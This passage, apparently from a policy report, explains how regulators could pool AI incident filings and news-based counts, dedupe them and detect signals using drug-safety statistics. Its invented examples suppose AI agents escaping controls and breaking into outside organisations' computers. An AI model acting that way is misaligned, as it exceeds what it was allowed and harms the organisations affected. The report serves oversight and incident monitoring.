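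False merges would be a worse problem for AI regulators because they have so few events that each one lost matters more. If a flaw in a shared tool let agents escape at two developers in the same week, the two records would agree on date and type. If the names were missing, an analyst would reasonably conclude that one event had been filed twice. The merged record would hide that the flaw had affected two companies, which is one of the main things pooling could reveal.

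A regulator can limit the harm by linking records without deleting any, so that a later reader can undo a mistake, and by publishing a range when some matches are uncertain. If officials were sure of two matches among the 29 filings in the example and unsure of two more, they could report between 25 and 27 events. The example has only 204 pairs to compare, few enough for an official to read in person, whereas the software behind VigiBase compares about a billion pairs a second. When two filings look alike, the official can also ask the developer whether they describe the same event.

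### One number for each event

A shared case number would make most of this guesswork unnecessary for compulsory filings. Under ICH's guide, drug-safety reports must carry a worldwide case number. Anyone who passes a report on may add their own number but must not change the worldwide one, and ICH tells recipients to accept that number as it stands.

For AI, the developer should create the number when it first files anywhere and repeat it in every later filing and update. If each regulator issued its own number, a company that filed in three places on the same day would receive three. The number should be random, because one that contained the company's name would identify the company. Regulators could then find their common events by comparing lists of numbers, without exchanging narratives. The overlap would also be a more reliable basis for estimating how many events nobody reported. Neither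 California's nor New York's law requires such a number, but a developer could voluntarily include one in its statement.

*Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* notes that exact matching rarely joins records that don't belong together, but misses true pairs whenever someone mistypes or omits an identifier. Drug reports can also produce false matches. In a preliminary check, Barrett and colleagues found that only about 76% of the pairs linked through the field for earlier case numbers were real duplicates. Plain numbers can match by chance, so Barrett's team accepted only those with a recognisable country prefix and treated a match as one piece of evidence among several. Such links were also scarce, at about 65,000 pairs in a database that then held some 36 million reports.

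A developer could also give two separate escapes the same number, deliberately or not, so that they were counted as one. Regulators would need to read the descriptions in filings with matching numbers before merging them. Users, employees and journalists won't know the number, so their reports would still need record linkage. The numbered filings could help improve that linkage. Sayers and colleagues describe researchers who treated records with the same hospital or health-service number as true matches, and used them to measure how often other details agreed. Regulators could do the same with filings that share a confirmed event number, and over time replace invented probabilities like those above with measured ones.

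## Combining compulsory filings with counts drawn from the news

Matching records shows which events appear in both the news and regulators' files, but it doesn't make the two sources comparable. A total that adds filings to news cases depends on what companies decide to file and what journalists decide to cover, as well as on how often AI systems fail.

### How the OECD monitor collects cases

The news service that groups articles for the OECD monitor is Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 of them a day. The monitor turns these groups into entries in five steps:

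1. The monitor retrieves about 1,000 groups a day that carry tags for AI concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
2. A small language model reads each group's summary and discards groups that seem unrelated to harm. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately, and the group takes the most common label. If two of its three articles describe only a possible harm, an "incident" becomes a "hazard".
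4. Another model writes the title, summary, country, type of harm and severity from three articles, which come from different, highly ranked outlets.
5. The system merges duplicate entries (see "Finding the same event filed in several places").

The OECD says in one place that its monitor records about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another about 30. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in 2026. All the language models the OECD names come from OpenAI, whose own incidents the monitor records. Human readers could check a sample of entries to see whether this affects the labels.

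### How the AI Incident Database collects cases

According to its history page, the AI Incident Database now gets its cases from volunteers, but its founders built the early collection by searching Google and reading relevant links in the top three pages of results. The editors count near misses as well as harms, and they do not rule on whether every claim in a report is true.

Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. Most submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that one prolific person often supplies many of the reports on a single incident. One such contributor stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. The number of reports attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of its importance,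 and new entries could drop just because a few volunteers were busy.

### What news-based records miss

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, record it and tell someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. Differences in the probability of passing each stage compound. With invented figures, an event with a 0.9 probability of passing each of the six stages has a 53% chance of reaching the database, and at 0.6 the chance is less than 5%.

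Language and country affect several of these stages. *From Incidents to Insights* finds that submissions to the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a natural disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to receive equal coverage in American media. AI failures probably face similar barriers to coverage.

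Incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to the US financial regulator. Sometimes the record names a famous company because nobody knows who else was involved. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of the AI Incident Database's cases since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. When a scam spreads on Facebook, for example, the coverage names Meta but often not the tool that produced the scam.

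Sudden, visible harms are more newsworthy than slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion rarely produces an event that anyone could report. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or thousands. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to influence the decisions, and the harm continued long afterwards because the authorities took many of the children into care.

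### What filings miss

The legal thresholds (see "What counts as a reportable incident under each law") exclude most of the incidents the news covers. For incidents that meet the thresholds, the number of filings depends on how well companies detect failures and how they interpret the law.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that invests in monitoring will find more events and may file more reports than a careless competitor whose models fail more often.

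Lawyers have to decide whether an event must be reported. A filing creates a record that could matter in a later lawsuit, even if it is not an admission of wrongdoing. Fear of liability should affect doubtful cases most, because a company can defend a decision not to file. *Whose Risks Count?* offers the closest evidence on how companies make such decisions, but it covers disclosures to investors. It cannot show whether a company left out an incident because the incident cost nothing or because the company did not disclose the cost. It also excludes privately held companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

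Filings can rise after a serious breach because companies may search their old logs and find earlier events they had overlooked. Outsiders search harder too. For example, the claims about RubyGems concerned events in May but came out only in September, two months after the Hugging Face breach. If many new filings describe old events, better searching probably explains much of the increase. Regulators can limit this distortion by plotting incidents by the date they happened. Counts for recent periods will then look too low until late discoveries are reported, so officials should mark them as provisional.

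### How adding the sources creates a false trend

The table uses invented counts and assumes that analysts have already removed duplicates.

| Source | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| News-based monitor | 30 | 27 |
| California filings | 6 | 5 |
| New York filings | Law not yet in force | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 40 |

The total rises by 11% from 2026 to 2027 entirely because of New York's new reporting law. Both sources that existed in 2026 recorded fewer events in 2027. A minister who saw only the totals might conclude that AI had become more dangerous.

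News-based counts can mislead even without a new source. Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes an "exponential increase" in incidents, but at a January conference the OECD (2026) reported that incidents had remained a stable share of all AI-related news events. This suggests that incident stories grew about as fast as AI news overall. It doesn't show whether the harm per use of AI changed, because the amount of news doesn't measure how much AI is used.

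The simplest safeguard is to keep the source of every record as a variable and plot each source separately. Analysts should also record each change of method, such as the OECD monitor's switch to language models in November 2024. The monitor previously used conventional machine learning and, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data* page, scored the tone of each article from its first five sentences. Until the OECD finishes relabelling older entries with the new method, a jump at the end of 2024 could come from the switch.

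Analysts can then model what each source is likely to catch:

expected count = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × chance that the source catches an incident

Suppose that 75 incidents happen each year. If a monitor catches 40% of them in the first year and 60% in the second, its count rises from 30 to 45. A 50% rise in incidents with no change in coverage would produce the same two counts. Analysts cannot distinguish these explanations using the counts alone, so they need outside evidence about coverage, such as an audit of company logs or the overlap with another list.

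Comparing trends within one source avoids some of this difficulty. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out in a comparison of two periods if the measurement method stays the same. A monitor that always misses 60% of incidents would still correctly show that incidents had doubled. The argument fails if coverage changes, and media interest in AI has changed a great deal since 2022.

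### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists use it to count animals. They mark and release one group, catch a second group later, and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose that regulators hold 12 filings for a year, a monitor lists 30 news cases, and six events appear in both. These numbers are invented. The news covered six of the 12 filed events, or half. If it also covered half of all other events, the 30 news cases are half of the total:

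12 × 30 / 6 = 60 events

The two lists together contain 12 + 30 − 6 = 36 different events, so about 24 of the estimated 60 appear in neither. The overlap also suggests that the news covers roughly 50% of events (6 of the 12 in the filings) and the filings roughly 20% (6 of the 30 in the news).

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same kind of event, in the same place and period.
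- Every record describes a real event, and analysts have matched the lists correctly.
- An event's presence in one list does not change its chance of appearing in the other.
- In at least one list, every event has the same chance of appearing.

The first assumption fails when the news count includes incidents that don't legally require a filing. If only ten of the 30 news cases, including the six matched ones, meet the legal test for a filing, the estimate becomes 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 reportable events. Analysts should apply one definition to both lists before calculating the estimate.

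Matching errors matter because the overlap is so small. If analysts miss one true match, the overlap falls to five and the estimate rises to 72. If they match one pair wrongly, the overlap rises to seven and the estimate falls to about 51. Even with perfect matching, chance leaves a wide range. A standard correction for small samples gives an estimate of 57, with an approximate 95% range that extends up to 80 and cannot go below the 36 events already on record.

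The third and fourth assumptions are the least realistic for AI incidents. A company's announcement may prompt both a filing and a news story, and severe events are more likely to enter either list. Statisticians call this positive dependence. It makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, and because the overlap is the denominator, the estimate comes out too low.

The next table shows the effect with invented numbers. The true total is 80 events.

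| | Severe events | Milder events | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Filings | 6 (30%) | 6 (10%) | 12 |
| News cases | 15 (75%) | 15 (25%) | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Estimate | 20 | 60 | 60 when calculated from the combined lists |

The combined lists are the same as before and again give an estimate of 60, which is 20 too low. Estimating severe and milder events separately gives 20 and 60, which add up to the true total of 80. In practice the groups would be too small for this to work reliably. The number of milder events on both lists has to be a whole number, and the estimate for that group is 90 if the number is one and 45 if it is two.

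Dependence between the two sources can also make their overlap too small and the estimate too high. Companies may file incidents from internal use that journalists never hear about, while journalists cover harms to users that companies decide not to file. A third list, such as reports from employees, would help analysts check which effect is stronger. Without one, officials should publish the estimate as a rough indication of how many incidents are missing and avoid comparing it from year to year.

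### The exposure problem

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI systems were becoming safer, because that requires a rate, and a rate needs a measure of exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes self-driving cars as the one field of AI where this problem largely does not exist, because regulators know both the number of crashes and the miles driven. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year.

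Chatbot use has no standard measure of exposure comparable to miles driven, so Mengesha and colleagues constructed one to study how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. They combined estimates of weekly users with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published evaluations to estimate how often a chatbot replied badly, and arrived at 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations grew by a factor of 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled, so the share that were harmful fell by nearly half.

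The growth in users cancels out of that last result. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies, so harm per conversation is the average share of bad replies. The apparent improvement therefore depends on OpenAI's evaluations of its own models and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave similarly. They rate their confidence as medium. Their simulation gives a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, 10% that the danger was growing, and 32% that the trend was too unclear to classify.

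The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's agents escape their controls four times in one year and eight times in the next, while their tasks rise from 1 million to 5 million. Escapes per million tasks fall from 4 to 1.6. But if only tasks with internet access allow an escape, and those stay at 200,000 a year, the rate per 100,000 such tasks doubles from 2 to 4. Santoro finds the same difficulty in healthcare, where the denominator could be every output of a model, every decision a clinician makes with its help, or every patient visit in which an AI system is active.

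Regulators who want incident rates would have to ask developers for usage figures, separately from incident filings and preferably broken down by the conditions that make an incident possible.

### Borrowing phases from public health

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, try to manage without exact rates. Health agencies often know too little to measure an epidemic precisely, so they decide which phase it has reached and respond accordingly. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

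1. no evidenced occurrence
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion, without effective controls
4. endemic (persistently common) and unmitigated
5. endemic and mitigated
6. rare and mitigated

The method corrects news-based counts for late reporting, divides them by a measure of exposure, and adjusts for media attention where necessary. It then uses statistical models to look for dates when the pattern changed, and experts use the results to choose a phase. The data come from the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

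Self-driving cars allowed a test against compulsory records. Abraham and colleagues compared 75 incidents in the database with the collisions that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, and the DMV up to 22. The monthly correlation was only 0.12, and no delay of up to six months made it statistically significant. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance, a kappa of 0.06. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although its stated dates span 74.)

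The news record did not follow the compulsory one even within a single technology, which is the strongest evidence here against using news trends in place of filings. Comparing trends within a source can therefore still mislead. The two records are not perfectly comparable, because California's filings include minor collisions that no newspaper would report, and the database includes some incidents outside the state. The same mismatch would arise between news reports and frontier developers' filings.

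From late 2020 to late 2024, the raw number of incidents was flat while incidents per million miles fell. That decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with no change in the rate. The mileage figures therefore give weaker support than the paper suggests for Abraham and colleagues' conclusion that growth in driving, rather than rising danger, explains the counts.

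Abraham and colleagues accept that the models alone are inadequate but argue that informed people can do better. Using only the database, they identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The last two roughly match important changes in the DMV record. They report no test with an independent panel that had not seen the DMV data, so their result does not show how well other experts would do. They also identified changes in exposure, meaning how many cars were on the road, rather than in how dangerous each car was.

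The deepfake study had no compulsory record to compare with. It used 296 incidents and estimated exposure from the GitHub stars (programmers' bookmarks for software projects) of eight deepfake tools. After adjusting for Google searches, the model showed a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when the model's settings were changed, but every version used the same news reports and GitHub proxy, so a bias in either would affect them all. Stars also measure programmers' interest rather than how many fake videos people make, and they exclude commercial tools that are not on GitHub.

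Choosing the phase also required judgement. Under the full set of rules, the period since 2022 was "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the risk. The two labels imply different policies, so a regulator using the model would need to publish the evidence for its choice along with the label.

The phase model therefore does not avoid the exposure problem. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that without a compulsory measure of exposure, the phases describe patterns of reporting, not risk per use. Frontier developers' filings would add another difficulty because there will be so few. If 12 filings were spread randomly over a year, about four months would have none, and the model would classify each of those months as "no evidenced occurrence".

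## Detecting a signal in a few dozen pooled reports

After officials have coded the pooled reports and matched the duplicates, they can look for patterns, such as one developer having an unusual number of one kind of incident. They cannot calculate incident rates, because the filings don't include how much each system was used. Drug regulators have long had the same difficulty. They receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, but often don't know how many people took each drug.

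Drug regulators get round this with disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one kind of event makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about all other products. If liver damage accounts for 10% of the reports about one drug and 2% of the reports about all others, the regulator has a reason to examine that drug. Analysts use versions of this test on VigiBase, on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reports, and on EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) database. For AI incidents, the developer would take the place of the drug.

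### The two-by-two table

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool contains 40 reports. Ten concern developer A. Eight of the 40 describe an AI system gaining unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers, and five of those eight concern A.

| | Outside access | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | *a* = 5 | *b* = 5 | 10 |
| All other developers | *c* = 3 | *d* = 27 | 30 |
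| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the measures that drug-safety analysts calculate from such a table. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of A's reports that involve outside access by the same share for everyone else:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (5/10) / (3/30) = 5.0

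The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (5/5) / (3/27) = 9.0

The odds ratio is larger because outside access makes up half of A's reports. When an event is a small share of every product's reports, as most side effects are, the two measures are nearly equal.

The information component (IC), the measure used with VigiBase, starts from the number of reports A would have if developer and incident type were unrelated. A filed a quarter of all reports, so it should have a quarter of the eight outside-access reports, which is an expected count *E* of 10 × 8 / 40 = 2. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected one, usually with 0.5 added to each so that tiny counts don't produce extreme values:

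IC = log₂ [(*a* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)] = log₂ (5.5 / 2.5) ≈ 1.14

An IC of 0 means that A has exactly the expected number of reports, and each extra point doubles the ratio.

Chance could also have produced this table. If the eight outside-access labels were assigned to the 40 reports at random, A would have about a 0.015 probability of receiving five or more of them, by Fisher's exact test.

### Flags and signals

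Drug regulators set thresholds in advance and examine every drug-event pair that crosses one. Cutroneo and colleagues insist on distinguishing the result of the calculation, which they call a signal of disproportionate reporting (here, a flag), from a signal in the full sense, which exists only after someone has judged that the reports deserve investigation.

The table applies the common rules to developer A. The last column assumes that three of the 40 reports describe the same outside-access event involving A. Removing the two duplicates leaves 38 reports, with outside access accounting for three of A's eight and three of the other 30.

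| Rule for a flag | 40 reports | 38 reports, duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least three reports, and the lower 95% limit of the PRR above 1 | PRR 5.0, limit 1.45: flag | PRR 3.75, limit 0.93: no flag |
| At least three reports, PRR of 2 or more, and chi-square of 4 or more | Chi-square 5.2: flag | Chi-square 1.8: no flag |
| At least three reports, and the lower 95% limit of the ROR above 1 | ROR 9.0, limit 1.61: flag | ROR 5.4, limit 0.84: no flag |
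| Lower 95% limit of the IC above 0 | IC 1.14, limit −0.42: no flag | IC 0.99, limit −1.08: no flag |
| Fisher's exact test, one-sided | *p* ≈ 0.015 | *p* ≈ 0.094 |

Two duplicate reports of one event were enough to create a flag under three of the rules. Without them, the ratio of 3.75 still looks alarming, but it is based on three events, and random assignment would give A at least that many about once in 11 tries. Two duplicates would rarely matter in a database of millions of reports.

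The IC rule is the strictest here. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of the side effects of an eye medicine, uses a standard approximation for its lower limit: IC − 3.3 × (*a* + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (*a* + 0.5)^(−3/2). If a pool of 40 reports includes ten from A and eight of outside access, that limit rises above zero only if A accounts for at least seven of the eight. Whether these 40 reports produce a flag therefore depends on a rule written for medicines. Cutroneo and colleagues note that analysts may change the minimum number of reports to suit the database.

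Pooling helps most directly by making it easier to reach the minimum of three reports. If the AI Office had received reports of two of A's five events, New York another two and California the last one, no single regulator could have flagged them, however unusual they were.

### Shrinking estimates that rest on few reports

A ratio of 3.0 may come from 3 events when 1 was expected, or from 15 events when 5 were expected. The second is much stronger evidence, but ranking developers by raw ratio places the two equally. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the group's average, and moving it further when it rests on few reports. *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Carfilzomib*, a study of a cancer drug, credits the version used in drug safety to the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, and explains that unshrunk ratios are too sensitive to random variation when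 events are rare.

A hierarchical gamma-Poisson model does the shrinking in two levels:

1. Each combination of developer and incident type has a true ratio λ, and its count of reports *n* follows a Poisson distribution with mean *E* × λ.
2. The true ratios of all the combinations follow a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / β. This is the prior, and describes how much developers plausibly differ before anyone looks at a particular one.

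Combining the levels gives a simple formula for the best estimate of λ:

estimate = (*n* + α) / (*E* + β)

If α and β are both 2, the prior average is 1, meaning no excess. Three events against an expected 1 give a raw ratio of 3.0, which shrinks to (3 + 2) / (1 + 2) = 1.67, losing two-thirds of its excess over 1. Fifteen events against an expected 5 give the same raw ratio, but it shrinks only to (15 + 2) / (5 + 2) = 2.43. Developer A's raw ratio of 2.5, from 5 events against an expected 2, shrinks to 1.75.

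Setting the prior's α and β to 2 therefore has the same effect as adding two observed and two expected events to every combination, so real reports outweigh the prior only when the expected count is well above 2.

### How much the prior matters

Nobody knows how much AI developers differ, so officials would have to choose α and β. The table applies three choices to the same counts. Its second column gives the range that would contain 95% of true ratios if the prior were right.

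| α and β | Range of true ratios | 3 events, 1 expected | 5 events, 2 expected (developer A) | 15 events, 5 expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 5.0 | 2.33 | 2.20 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 0.12 to 2.8 | 1.67 | 1.75 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.7 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.67 |

The first row is the information component before taking the logarithm (log₂ 2.20 is 1.14). Adding 0.5 to both counts amounts to assuming that developers may differ enormously. An official who assumes they are broadly alike, as in the last row, would barely react to A.

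The choice of α and β also changes the ranking. The combination with three events ranks above developer A when both are 0.5, but below it when both are 2 or 10. If an office can investigate only one of them, its pick would depend on values that cannot be justified from the reports.

Analysts of large drug databases avoid most of this problem by estimating the prior from the data. The Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker (MGPS), for example, sets the prior from the spread of ratios across all drug-event pairs in the database, and analysts usually flag a pair only if the lower end of a 90% interval is at least 2. The equivalent limit in the simple model, with α and β at 2, is 0.82 for developer A and 1.55 for the combination with 15 events, so neither qualifies. Forty reports spread over several developers and types give very little information about the spread of true ratios. Officials could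 borrow a prior from older public records, such as the AI Incident Database, but those records over-represent famous companies and would exaggerate the differences between developers. The safest course is to run the analysis under several settings, publish them, and treat a combination as notable only if it ranks near the top under all of them.

### When the regulator explains the pattern

Pooling adds a complication that a single regulator doesn't have. Laws differ in what they require companies to report, so a developer's mix of incidents depends partly on where it files. Suppose that each event in the example reached only one regulator, and that the 40 reports divide as follows. (The numbers are again invented.)

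| Source | Developer A: outside access / all reports | Others: outside access / all reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| California | 0 of 2 | 0 of 25 |
| Pool | 5 of 10 | 3 of 30 |

The counts in the bottom row produced the ratio of 5.0, which flagged A because A filed mostly in Europe. The EU's code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody, and California's law generally doesn't, so every outside-access report is in the AI Office's file. Among the AI Office's reports, outside access accounts for 63% of A's and 60% of everyone else's. If officials calculate the expected count separately for each regulator and add the results, A should have 8 × 8 / 13 = 4.9 outside-access reports, and it has five.

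MGPS calculates its expected counts within groups for a similar reason. A hierarchical model can go further by giving each regulator its own factor for each incident type, and shrinking those factors too, so that a regulator with three reports doesn't get an extreme factor. The model cannot separate the two explanations if each developer files in only one place, because then there are no reports from other developers to compare.

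Adjusting can also hide a real problem. If outside access is reportable only in Europe, a developer whose agents often break into other companies will have many European filings because of those break-ins. Comparing it only with other developers' European filings, which are also mostly break-ins, would make it look ordinary. Officials should calculate the ratio with and without the adjustment. If the results differ, they could ask the other developers whether they had similar break-ins that California did not require them to report.

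A similar choice arises over which developers and products to compare. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tests comparing a drug only with others in its therapeutic area. The AI equivalent would compare coding agents only with other coding agents, since a chatbot without tools has little ability to break into computer systems. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that a narrower comparison may lose true signals. Heart damage from a cancer drug may stand out against all medicines but not against other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. They recommend starting with the full database and using narrower groups as a check. A pool of 40 reports is another reason to start with the full database, because a subgroup might contain only five.

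### Sixty comparisons at once

Developer A's *p*-value of 0.015 is correct only if officials had decided beforehand to ask about A and outside access. They would probably check every developer against every type of incident, and six developers and ten types make 60 combinations. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, officials should expect three false alarms and would get at least one about 95% of the time.

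The true figure is lower in small tables because reports come in whole numbers. With 40 reports spread evenly, each developer has about seven and each type about four. Two reports of the same type for one developer would give a *p*-value of about 0.13, and three would give 0.013, with no possible value between them. A test at the 5% level therefore produces a false alarm only 1.3% of the time. Even if no developer differed from any other, though, 60 such tests would produce at least one false alarm in roughly half of all reviews.

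The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here 0.05 / 60 is about 0.0008, so A would need seven of the eight outside-access reports for its result to pass. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. If officials accepted a rate of one in five, A's result would pass only if at least four other combinations had *p*-values at least as low.

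Officials could also run fewer tests. If they committed before the year began to testing A on only three types of incident, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.017 and A's result would pass. The evidence is the same five reports in every case, but the threshold depends on how many tests the officials run.

Drug-safety researchers often neglect the problem of multiple comparisons. Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015), in *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance*, call the large number of simultaneous comparisons a common limitation of drug-report databases. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 studies, most of which did not deal with the problem adequately. In an AI pool, a strict correction would leave almost nothing to flag, so choosing a few serious incident types in advance is more useful. Analysts can still list the remaining combinations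 for reading, without claiming that any of them is unusual.

### Checking again every quarter

Officials will also repeat the analysis as reports arrive, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a type of incident occurs once a quarter on average across the industry, and officials check the total so far and raise an alarm if the chance of a total at least that high is below 5%. They would then raise an alarm at four events by the end of the first quarter, six by the second, seven by the third or nine by the fourth. Checking every quarter instead of only at the end of the year increases the share of years with a false alarm from about 2.1% to about 5.4%.

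Sequential tests make the threshold for each look at the data stricter, so that the whole series has a fixed chance of a false alarm. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) lists them among 15 methods that researchers have used on healthcare databases. Like Sentinel, those databases record who took each drug, so analysts can predict how many events to expect by each date. AI regulators would have to estimate that number from earlier years' reports.

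Late reports complicate every test for a signal. Abraham and colleagues found that news reports of self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the events, and that 57% of months had no incidents. Compulsory filings should arrive sooner, but an official who tests the latest quarter as soon as it ends may flag a developer only because it files faster than the others.

### One famous event can hide another developer's problem

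Disproportionality compares each developer with all the others, so a surge of reports about one company changes everyone's ratio. Suppose that after a widely reported breach, developer B searches its logs and files 12 outside-access reports covering separate old events. The pool grows to 52 reports, and outside access now accounts for 15 of the 42 from developers other than A. A's PRR falls from 5.0 to 1.4. Although A's own record hasn't changed, no rule would flag it.

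Drug-safety analysts call this masking, and Covid-19 vaccines caused the largest recent case. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, found that 49.2% of VigiBase's reports for 2021 concerned only those vaccines. They looked at 35 side effects whose share of reports had at least tripled in a year and counted the drugs flagged for each, with and without the vaccine reports. For chills, 283 drugs were flagged with the vaccine reports included and 443 without them. For limb discomfort, the figures were 155 and 330.

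The FDA's main database was almost unaffected because the United States collects vaccine reports in a separate system. Pooling has a drawback here, since a global collection includes every participant's reporting surges. Montes-Grajales and colleagues recommend analysing a version without the vaccine-only reports.

The same remedy works for the AI example, where leaving out B's 12 reports restores A's ratio to 5.0. Dividing the ratio without the surge by the ratio with it (5.0 / 1.4) gives a masking ratio of about 3.6. B's reports still describe real events, so officials should run the analysis both with and without them. Even without a surge, they could repeat the analysis leaving out each developer in turn, which takes minutes for six developers. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and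 mostly affects rarely reported events, but every event is rare in a pool of 40 reports.

A developer's reporting habits can produce the same effect. If A had also filed 20 minor near misses of other kinds, outside access would account for five of its 30 reports instead of five of ten, and its ratio would fall to 1.7. A company that files only its worst incidents would look worse than one that reports everything. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise against using these ratios to compare the safety of two drugs or treating the absence of a flag as evidence that a drug is safe. The ratio also cannot reveal a fault that affects every developer equally, because such a fault would raise both sides of the comparison.

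### How well the methods work for medicines

Regulators have tested these methods against problems they later confirmed. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) examined 191 products and the 532 side effects that regulators added to the products' official descriptions between September 2003 and March 2007. It applied the first rule in the table of flags retrospectively to see whether the rule would have flagged these side effects sooner than the usual methods had.

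Of the 405 side effects that EMA classed as medically important, the rule flagged 217 (53.6%) before regulators raised them, by an average of 2.45 years. It flagged 79 (19.6%) only afterwards and missed 109 (26.9%) during the study period. Officials would have had to examine 1,561 flags, or about seven for each early warning. EMA concluded that the method should supplement, not replace, established ways of finding problems.

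An average lead of 2.45 years is valuable for a medicine that stays on sale for decades, but a developer may have retired an AI model before such a flag appears. Regulators would do better to group reports by developer or product type than by model version, although this would mix models that may behave differently.

EudraVigilance is also far larger than any likely pool of AI filings. *Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) tested signal detection on smaller sets of reports, using random samples of between 250 and 100,000 reports from VigiBase and each country's reports separately. The researchers then shuffled the data to remove any real link between drugs and side effects, and counted how many pairs the IC rule still flagged. They estimated the share of flags that are spurious by dividing this count by the number of flags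 in the original data.

The share was below 15% in all 110 countries the researchers analysed, and above 10% in only seven. They excluded 21 countries, all with fewer than 500 reports, because the original data gave fewer than five flags for each. They recommend at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for other subsets. They did not measure how many real problems the method missed, but they expect it to miss many in small databases.

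The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages VigiBase, concludes in a poster on the same question that the method may still be reliable in a very small database, but that it will generate few associations and reading the cases one by one is likely to find more. Forty reports is less than a tenth of the smaller minimum.

Other formulas are unlikely to change this much. *An evaluation of statistical approaches to postmarketing surveillance* compared the usual methods in simulations, and a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better the data fit a raised rate than a normal one, did best in almost all of them. *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine*, a study of two allergy drugs, notes that the PRR and ROR are prone to false alarms in small samples, and that methods with shrinkage reduce false alarms but may detect a signal later.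 In drug databases, performance depends more on the threshold than on the formula.

### Whether AI reports are too few and too varied

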